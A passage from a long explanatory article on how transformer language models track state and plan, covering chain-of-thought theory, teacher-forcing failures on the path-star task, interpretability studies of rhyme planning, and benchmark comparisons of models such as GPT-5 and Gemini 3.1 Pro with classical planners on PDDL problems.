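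Merrill and Sabharwal get the result in the last row by showing how a transformer can simulate a general-purpose computer one step at a time. At each step, the transformer writes down only what changed in the computer's memory. When it needs the content of some location, it looks back for the most recent change there. A dispatcher could find a truck the same way, using a logbook that records only departures and arrivals.

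Their proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work proved that transformers with standard attention can also imitate any computer if the chain can be as long as necessary. But Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps will often be too expensive in practice.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers trained to combine permutations of five objects. The models solved the problem well with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. To check whether the chain helped only by giving the models more examples to learn from, the researchers also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. These models did much worse than the ones with a chain of thought, especially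 when they had few layers, which suggests that the benefit comes from reading the state back. The theory also fits an earlier experiment in which models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately, since dots take time to write but don't record a state.

A written state helps only if the model uses it. Mozer and colleagues asked a version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It chose 42 in its chain of thought, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

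### Why transformers do well anyway

Mozer and colleagues regard chain of thought as an inefficient substitute for a better architecture. It uses up the context window, and people reading a novel don't need to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. In one of their examples, a man takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank, but when asked whether he would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. They attribute the mistake to the model working out the meaning of "bank" only in its higher layers, where the lower layers cannot use it when they process later words. They acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, although those models are still mostly built from the same kind of layer. That suggests training can do a lot to compensate for the limit.

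They also explain why transformers perform so well despite it. A transformer can look back at its entire input, so it can often retrieve the state instead of tracking it, as with the truck's last drive. For other problems it can learn shortcuts, such as combining updates in pairs. It can also split the state into parts. If a story follows two trucks, the model can update their locations separately, so neither chain of updates has to include the other.

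Mozer and colleagues propose adding recurrence, so that results from higher layers can reach lower layers when the model processes later tokens. Some recent designs run the same layers several times, which makes the stack deeper but doesn't remove the limit. Mozer and colleagues argue that a model can follow arbitrary updates indefinitely only if it processes its training text in order, which would lose much of the speed that made transformers practical. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid keep most of that speed because their updates, like swaps, can be combined in pairs. This works for some kinds of state but not for every update rule.

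### What the theorems cannot settle

The impossibility results concern the worst case and unlimited length. They would still hold if a transformer tracked every sequence of up to a million swaps and failed only on longer ones, or if it failed on just one sequence of each length.

The number of swaps a particular transformer can track depends on details that the theorems don't specify, such as how many layers each round of pairing takes. A 32-layer network that completed one round per layer could combine 2³², or about 4.3 billion, swaps, far more than a context window can hold. If each round took four layers, the limit would be 2⁸, or 256. Even a construction shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may find something else. Researchers have looked inside trained models to see which tracking methods they learn.

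The positive results have the same weakness. A proof that a transformer with a chain of thought can follow a sequence of swaps of any length shows that some set of parameters would do it perfectly. A trained model may still make occasional errors as it writes, and over hundreds of steps even a small error rate adds up. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

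None of these results helps a model track elapsed time, because more layers or written steps cannot recover information that is missing from the input.

### What next-token training can fail to teach

A model's architecture may allow it to solve a problem that it never learns to solve in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the path-star task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* to show how this can happen in planning. The model receives a map as a list of links in random order. Several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that leads to a given target. For example, if the paths from point 7 are 7–3–9–4, 7–12–5–8 and 7–1–6–2, and the target is 8, the correct answer is 7–12–5–8.

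The only difficult choice is the first step, because each later point has only one link leading onward. Three links lead from point 7, and the target, point 8, is at the far end of one path. The simplest solution is to work backwards from 8 to 5, then to 12, and then to 7, which shows that the first step is from 7 to 12.

Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, which means showing the model the correct text so far and training it to predict the next token. A model learning to predict the 5 has therefore already seen the correct 12, and only has to find the link from 12. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Because the cheat gives the right answer for every point after the first step, only the first step still trains the model to search backward, and that signal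 is too weak. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the cheat works however many examples there are.

The training curves in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) show this. The model soon predicts the start, the target and the later points perfectly. On new maps, however, its choice of first step never gets better than chance, even as it memorises the answers for the maps it trained on. When such a model has to write a whole path by itself, it picks a path at random and follows it without error, so it usually ends up in the wrong place.

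The failure comes from the training rather than the architecture. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a proof that this type of transformer can express a solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can ever teach one. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that a transformer learns the task if it is trained to predict several tokens at once, since it then has to predict later points without seeing the earlier ones. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training the model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

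A chain of thought would also make the task easy. The model could first write the path backwards, as 8, 5, 12, 7, looking up one link at a time, and then reverse the list. Teacher forcing on finished answers doesn't train a model to write these steps. Developers usually train reasoning models further by rewarding correct final answers, which reinforces steps that lead to them, so the path-star result is weaker evidence about those models.

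## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers cannot determine from theorems which methods a trained model has learned, so they examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

### Reading activations and changing them

In probing, a researcher records a model's activations on many inputs, then trains a much smaller program called a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict some fact from them. With the cups and balls, the probe might predict which ball is under cup 1 after the fifth swap. If the probe is right on new inputs, the activations contain that fact.

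A model may not use the information about later tokens that a probe finds in its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but continuing the series doesn't require a plan.

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and watch the output, which is called an intervention. One kind is activation patching. Suppose a model correctly answers that ball B ends up under cup 1. The researcher changes the first swap so that the right answer becomes D, runs the model again, and copies some activations from the original run into the altered one. If the answer goes back to B, the copied activations carried information that affects the answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*,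 score the effect as

(patched − altered) / (original − altered),

where each term is the log probability of B minus that of D in that run. A score of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the original preference. Other interventions suppress a representation or add one that was not there, which researchers call steering.

### How trained models track swaps

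Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for both three and five objects, and trained small transformers from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on them. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects without a chain of thought.

The number of positions at which a probe could read the right order roughly doubled from layer to layer, and patching gave the same pattern. A scan that combines neighbouring rearrangements before applying them, like the method that handled eight swaps in three rounds, would produce this doubling. A model that applied one rearrangement per layer would have the right order for only one more position at each layer.

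Other models learned a shortcut first. Reaching a given order of the balls takes either an odd or an even number of swaps, never both. A model can find out which by counting, as with the light switch, and this rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five balls. In these models, some attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens) focused on the rearrangements that amount to an odd number of swaps. A probe could read the odd-or-even result from early layers, and a scan in later layers picked out the right order from the remaining half. When the researchers patched the middle layers, the models answered with orders from the wrong half, so they were using the shortcut.

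The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which method a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas found no model that worked step by step, and none that used the constant-depth solution known to exist for three objects. The results partly match the theory, since trained transformers find the logarithmic method, but they also show that training may miss a solution the theory allows.

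### An automaton in the chain of thought

Models that write down each state need a different mechanism, because they only have to make one update at a time. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-like models on three tracking problems with 60 possible states each, including a version of the five-object problem. The models read the whole list of updates, then wrote the state after each update.

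Patching showed that the model computed the next state mostly in the last few layers, in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. With 60 states and 60 possible updates, there are 3,600 combinations of state and update, and 60 of them lead to any given next state. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a particular next state. Such a neuron became active mainly for combinations that lead to its state, and raised the probability that the model would write that state. Different histories activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and different neurons otherwise. This is how a finite-state automaton works, with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input.

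They also tampered with the written states. Errors in older states made almost no difference, but when the most recent state was wrong, accuracy on the next one fell to 1.7%. In these problems, applying the right update to a wrong state always gives a wrong result, so the failure shows that the model relies on what it has just written. A single error can therefore make every later state wrong. Training on examples with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the model learned to recover the true previous state from its earlier activations.

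### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit".

Researchers studying how a language model writes rhyming poetry expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. To check, they built an approximate copy of the model out of features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

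The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed as well, because "like a" suits a rabbit better than a habit. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. One line about a peaceful night instead described the path of "a lone white rabbit". Steering at other tokens in the carrot poem had no effect.

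This is strong evidence that the model used the word as a target. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

### Which models plan, and where

Smaller models can write the same kind of couplet without a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a strict test. A feature counts as part of a plan only if it represents a later word and suppressing it early removes that word, while also changing the next word and at least one in between. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed the test. Its features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word.

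The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. Of 60 simple programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They could not classify the other 36.

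In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal in the 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words before it. When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", Gemma 2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

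Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why the location of the intervention matters. In larger models from three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
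| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patching all layers at once. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B depended strongly on the line break. In that model, five attention heads around layers 28 to 30 copied most of the rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. The other models kept using the last word, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

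The change in the words before the rhyme is stronger evidence for Maar and colleagues' interpretation, that the model plans, than the effect at the last word. A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one would also show an effect at the last word. Ma and Rui's patching test used only five pairs of prompts, and they acknowledge that a patched representation might affect the output without playing the same role when the model writes normally.

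Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a much shorter distance. They asked Qwen3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "accountant" requires "an" before it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening the corresponding features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often corrected their mistakes. But even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Since Maar and colleagues tested models from the same family, the two teams probably disagree partly about how much influence on the earlier words counts as planning.

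### How far ahead the information reaches

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's activations on a prompt share with its later activations, just before it chooses each token. They compressed both into short codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

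The amount of information shared between a model's activations and later tokens depended on the task. In small models trained on an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead, but it stayed high in models trained to find paths through a map. On short paths, with two points between start and goal, the activations contained more information about the second point than the first, as one might expect if the model worked backward from the goal.

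This measure is only a correlation, and the activations also contain the map, so they could share information with a path even if the model has not yet chosen a route. A further test makes it less likely that the map alone explains the shared information. Each map had two correct paths and a decoy. On short paths, the activations shared 6 to 8 times as much information with the correct path that the model did not take as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to between 1.4 and 1.9.

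Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction reached 92% accuracy on the short paths. The path-star failure therefore doesn't mean that this training always prevents models from learning to look ahead, although the two tasks use different maps. On the longer paths, accuracy was 60%, compared with 85% for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

Models seem to look ahead less when writing ordinary prose. Ma and Rui's probes could not predict the eighth token ahead, about a line of verse away, any better than a guess based on word frequencies. Choosing a line's last word in advance is planning in a limited sense. The model works toward a goal, but it doesn't have to check the preconditions of a series of actions, as it would in the delivery job.

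### Dates in the activations

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark published evidence that language models represent historical dates linearly, so a probe can estimate when something happened from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe's success does not show that the model uses this information to answer questions.

Lindsey and colleagues found features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to calculate dates. One was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It helped with plain sums such as 36 + 59, but it was also active in a table of astronomical observations. Earlier periods in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a journal citation, the same feature helped the model work out the year from the volume number and the founding date. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus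 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

A model can represent a date internally and calculate with it, but neither ability lets it work out how long it has been running. The date of the fall of the Berlin Wall is the same whether the model reads about it today or in a year, but elapsed time can change while the text stays the same. In that case, without a timestamp, the model computes the same activations after a short wait as after a long one, apart from small numerical differences, so no probe could recover the delay.

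### Mechanisms and long tasks

Finding a mechanism shows that a model can carry out a computation in the cases examined, but the mechanism may fail on longer sequences. Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 20 updates, then tested them on slightly longer ones, using a version of the model meant to handle extra length better. They counted an answer as correct only if every state was right.

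| Number of updates | Transformer with a chain of thought | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 100% |
| 22 | 87% | 100% |
| 23 | 53% | 100% |
| 25 | 9% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 100% |

The automaton inside the transformer looked almost perfect at the lengths the transformer was trained on, but accuracy fell on longer sequences, even though the automaton's rule doesn't depend on length. The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained also lost accuracy steeply at some point beyond about 100 rearrangements, although those that used only the scan generally stayed accurate over longer sequences than those with the shortcut.

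Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their prompts are short, and most of the other models studied are small enough for academic researchers to analyze in detail. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the scan or the shortcut to follow situations described in ordinary language, which is closer to what an agent has to do over hundreds of actions.

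## Tests on formal planning problems

A model that can choose a rhyme in advance may still be unable to write a long plan in which every action is possible. To test this, researchers give models formal planning problems. The prompt describes the initial state, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects, in PDDL or plain English, and often includes a solved example. If the model replies with a plan in English, a simple program translates it into PDDL. A validator, usually VAL, then checks whether every action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal.

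### A Blocksworld problem

Blocksworld, a favourite test, has coloured blocks on a table and one hand that can hold a single block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

- *Pick up* takes a clear block from the table, if the hand is empty.
- *Unstack* takes a clear block off another block, if the hand is empty.
- *Put down* places the block in the hand on the table.
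- *Stack* places the block in the hand on top of another block, if that block is clear.

In an example from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block starts on the orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one, which can be reached in four actions.

| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | Red on blue, yellow on orange, hand empty |
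| Unstack yellow from orange | Red on blue, orange on the table, yellow in the hand |
| Put down yellow | Red on blue, orange and yellow on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Red on blue, yellow on the table, orange in the hand |
| Stack orange on red | Orange on red, red on blue, yellow on the table, hand empty |

A typical invalid plan leaves out the second action and goes straight from unstacking yellow to picking up orange and stacking it on red. The plan looks reasonable, but the validator rejects it at "pick up orange" because the hand is still holding the yellow block. A plan can also run without error and end in the wrong state.

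OpenAI's GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions. After putting the yellow block down, it also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table, which the goal didn't require. The plan is still valid, so it counts as a success.

### Early results

PlanBench comes from a group around Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. The group objected that most claims about planning in language models relied on everyday tasks, where a model may be repeating something from its training text. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) adds that people reading a wedding plan tend to assume it would work, even if someone following it would get stuck.

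GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems in the main PlanBench set, which have three to five blocks each. Another test measured only state tracking: GPT-4 was given a state and a list of valid actions, and had to describe the resulting state. It was right 31.8% of the time, no better than when it had to find the plan itself. This is consistent with planning depending on state tracking, but a general weakness at such puzzles would produce the same pattern.

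To test how much the models relied on familiar words, the group made a version called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the names of actions and facts with misleading words or random strings but keeps the rules the same, so a classical planner performs just as it did before. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading words and 2% of those with random strings.

To improve performance, Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved problems, after which it solved about 20% of the test set. They also gave GPT-4 an example with the state written out before and after every action and asked it to do the same. In theory, writing down the state lets a transformer track it for as long as necessary, but GPT-4's score rose only from 34.3% to 35.6%. An older model often failed problems it had previously solved when the researchers changed the example in the prompt. They concluded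 that the models mostly match patterns and don't build an internal model of the problem from its description. People who tried the Blocksworld problems did much better than the models.

The group still held this view of ordinary language models in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the model within a week.

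| 600 small Blocksworld problems | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Normal names | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | about 0% | 37.3% |

The group called this a "quantum improvement" but found that it did not hold up on larger problems. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, where the shortest plan has at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 actions. When the researchers changed 100 problems to make their goals impossible, the model recognised this in only 27 and wrote complete plans for 54. It also wrongly classified 11.5% of the solvable problems as impossible when the names in them were random strings.

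Running o1-preview on a hundred problems cost $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o, an ordinary model from the same company. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### The 2026 comparison with classical planners

A strong model might soon solve every problem in the five-block set, so Corrêa and colleagues used much harder ones. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, 360 in total. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions. Each model received the PDDL files, a short checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. VAL checked the result.

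Three classical planners ran on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, solved 204. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 233. OpenAI's models improved by an especially large margin, from none solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 157.

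The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 21 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches for children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 38 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 10 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
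| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples, take images and send data | 31 | 16 | 14 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 205 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. It solved about half as many Rovers problems as the planner did, and it also solved fewer in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. A lead of 11 problems is small with only one attempt at each. Picking the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 problems. The word "rival" in the paper's title is therefore more accurate than "surpass", which the paper also uses.

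GPT-5 wrote the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 actions and solved a lift problem. That is much longer than any valid plan from earlier models, but a long plan doesn't always require much search. The lift can take passengers one at a time, with four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination, and let them out. The largest problem had 470 passengers, so this method needs at most 1,880 actions. The hard part is keeping track of who is still waiting and where the lift is. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine lift problems. All three planners solved all of them, so Gemini more likely made a mistake in a long answer or ran out of room than failed to find a strategy.

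Gemini's chain of thought shows that it often takes a similar shortcut in Blocksworld, unstacking every block onto the table and then building the goal from scratch. This always works, and it makes the state easy to track because every block is clear and on the table before building starts. But it can waste many actions on blocks that were already in the right place. The test didn't penalise this because any valid plan counted. It also left out actions with durations.

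### Disguised problems

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, the same kind of disguise that had left GPT-4 with almost nothing.

| Model | Normal names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

All these models still do better on problems with familiar words, but the best one now does almost as well when the words are disguised. It uses many more tokens on those problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

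In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the disguised domains, Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, from their rules alone. It could then have used methods learned from the many published discussions of them. It never identified the other four. If recognition had kept its score up, the score should have fallen further in the domains it didn't recognise. But the number of problems solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. These results support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that the ability can't be reduced to remembering the domains.

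Disguising the problems still lowers success rates a great deal in some settings. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans have at most 12 actions. A model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every term renamed. It never refused to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so the model had far less room than Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out what the unfamiliar terms meant. A good score on disguised problems may therefore depend on a long chain of thought as well as the model.

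The classical planners ran on a single processor core and usually needed only seconds for the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time even where they solve as many problems. A classical planner is still the obvious choice for a problem already written in PDDL. The newest model in the comparison is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may well do better.

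### Shortest plans

Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder than finding one that works, because the planner has to rule out every shorter alternative. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro finds shortest plans remarkably well. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model.

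They used very large Blocksworld problems in which a few target blocks are buried in separate towers and have to form a new tower. If there are *k* target blocks and *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the shortest plan has

2 × (sum of *d*(*b*) over all targets) + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target except the lowest takes two to move into place. In the problem with four coloured blocks, the targets are orange, with one block on top of it, and red, with none. The formula gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, which matches the plan in the table.

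They ran LAMA on the same problems with a 60-second limit. This table gives the number of valid plans, with the number of shortest plans in brackets.

| What makes the problems larger | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers, one target | 48 | 13 (13) | 2 (2) |
| More towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 (9) | 5 (2) |
| More towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 (5) | 10 (5) |
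| Taller towers, more towers and more targets | 33 | 16 (16) | 7 (6) |

These numbers come from the paper's detailed results. The main text gives Gemini's success rate as about 58% for both sets in which only the number of towers grows, which doesn't match the 14 of 43 and 18 of 50 in the detailed results.

When Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem in the first or last set, its plan was always the shortest possible, and the longest of these plans had 619 actions. A*, a search method that guarantees shortest plans, solved almost nothing in the 60 seconds allowed. That limit is very short, though. Corrêa and colleagues gave the planners 30 minutes, and write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

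The problems also have an unusually simple solution. If each tower contains at most one target, clearing the targets and stacking them in order always gives the shortest plan, so a model that follows this method never has to compare alternatives. When a tower contains two targets, the method wastes two actions, because the upper target could go straight onto the growing goal tower instead of being set down first. Gemini usually missed this shortcut, and most of its valid plans were 25 to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has learned one efficient strategy and falls back on a worse one where the first doesn't apply. That seems right, and it means the results are better evidence of how accurately the model can carry out a good strategy than of its ability to find the best plan in general.

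Carrying it out is still difficult, because the prompt lists the facts about the blocks in random order. To find what is on top of a target, the model has to connect facts scattered through the list, much as in the path-star task, which transformers trained only to predict the next token fail. Summaries of Gemini's chain of thought show it naming the covering blocks one after another before it writes the plan. Successful answers used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, which suggests a step-by-step procedure. Gemini did about equally well when the researchers reworded the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers.

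Its failures are hard to predict. Among the tallest towers, it solved problems that required 405, 479, 557 and 619 actions but failed on ones that required 455 and 499. Some of its failed plans for problems that needed hundreds of actions contained only 2 or 16 actions. A user can't tell from a problem's size whether to trust the answer, so they have to check it.

### Models that propose and programs that check

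Kambhampati has argued for years that the checking should be part of the system. In his LLM-Modulo approach, the language model proposes a plan and a reliable outside program tests it. If the plan fails, the program reports the error, such as "you can't pick up orange because the hand is not empty", and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that pass, so every plan it returns is correct by the rules in the problem file, but it may run out of attempts and return nothing.

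Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that models that did poorly alone could still be useful in this role. Repeated feedback from VAL improved GPT-4's plans. They also gave language models' flawed plans to LPG, a classical planner that repairs a draft step by step, and it needed fewer search steps than when it started from a random or empty plan. They argue that real-world planning requires knowing which actions are available and what they do, then choosing some and putting them in an order that works. Language models have broad knowledge of the actions, while classical planners are good at ordering them.

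The plan checker has to be reliable, and a model that criticises its own plans may not be. According to *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), earlier research found that self-critique can make plans worse, and that the improvement from repeatedly generating and checking plans comes from the outside verifier.

A system can also have the model translate a request into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, who work for a company that uses planning to test video games, gave six models goals that game testers had written in informal English. Every model translated more than 92% correctly, and the best reached 96%. In *SokoBench* (2026), the model writes only the task file for a Sokoban puzzle, people supply the rules, and another program checks the file before a planner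 solves the puzzle. This took considerably longer than letting the model reason alone.

A mistake in translation is dangerous because the validator can't catch it. If the user wants the package in London, Ontario, and the model writes a goal for London, England, the planner will produce a valid plan that sends the package to the wrong country.

Language models can also write part of the planner. Most classical planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which branch to search next. One well-known heuristic estimates this distance as if actions never made anything false, which simplifies the calculation. Debnath and colleagues found that it ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans far more accurately than a neural network they had built for the purpose. In an earlier paper, from 2025, Corrêa and colleagues had language models write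 heuristics for particular domains as short programs. The model writes the program once for each domain, and the planner can then use it on any number of problems there. A bad heuristic may slow the search down or lead to a longer plan, but it can't produce an invalid one, because the planner still checks every precondition.

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see a broader shift toward having models generate whole solvers for a family of problems. These solvers can be verified and then run with little compute, without the model.

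### Which part of the system plans

The answer depends on who chooses the actions and who makes sure that they fit together.

| Arrangement | What the language model does | What other programs do | Result of a mistake by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Chooses and orders the actions | Nothing | A wrong plan |
| Model and validator | Chooses and orders the actions | Reject invalid plans and report errors | Another attempt, or no plan |
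| Translation | Describes the problem in PDDL | Search for the plan and check it | A valid plan for the wrong problem, or no plan |
| Model-written heuristic | Writes a guide for the search | Search for the plan and check it | A slower search or a longer plan |

When a model translates a problem into a formal language for a classical planner, the planner does the planning. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that success is then no evidence about the model's own planning ability. Writing a heuristic requires some knowledge of the domain but not the plan for any particular problem.

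When a model generates plans and a validator tests them, it is less clear how much of the planning the model does. If the validator only answers yes or no and the model produces a valid plan on the first or second try, the model did nearly all the planning. If it takes fifty tries, the system is searching at random and the validator recognises the solution. Detailed error messages leave less of the work to the model. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly object that when a person keeps correcting a chatbot until its plan works, the person may be doing the planning.

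Corrêa and colleagues tested the first arrangement. The models had no tools and a single attempt, and VAL only checked their answers, so the models did the planning on these problems themselves. That refutes the strong claim in the title of a 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan. Bohnet and colleagues describe that paper as arguing that the models lack an internal world model and so cannot generate correct plans by themselves. A system that writes valid plans for 231 problems full of meaningless names must have some way of working out what actions do, even if it does part of this in its chain of thought.

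Kambhampati's group had already partly revised its view by then. In October 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* described reasoning models as "significantly better–but still fallible–generators" for use within LLM-Modulo. The description also fits the later models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and nothing in the model guarantees that its next plan will work. The results therefore refuted the case against planning by models alone, but not the case for checking their plans externally. Corrêa and colleagues themselves recommend combining the flexibility of language models with the guarantees of classical planners.

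An outside check requires someone to have correctly written down the actions, their effects and the starting state. That is realistic for a delivery company, but nobody has such a description for an agent that has to answer emails, book a venue and chase up a supplier. In that case, the model itself has to detect when an action has failed or the situation has changed.

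## Tests of carrying out many steps without losing the state

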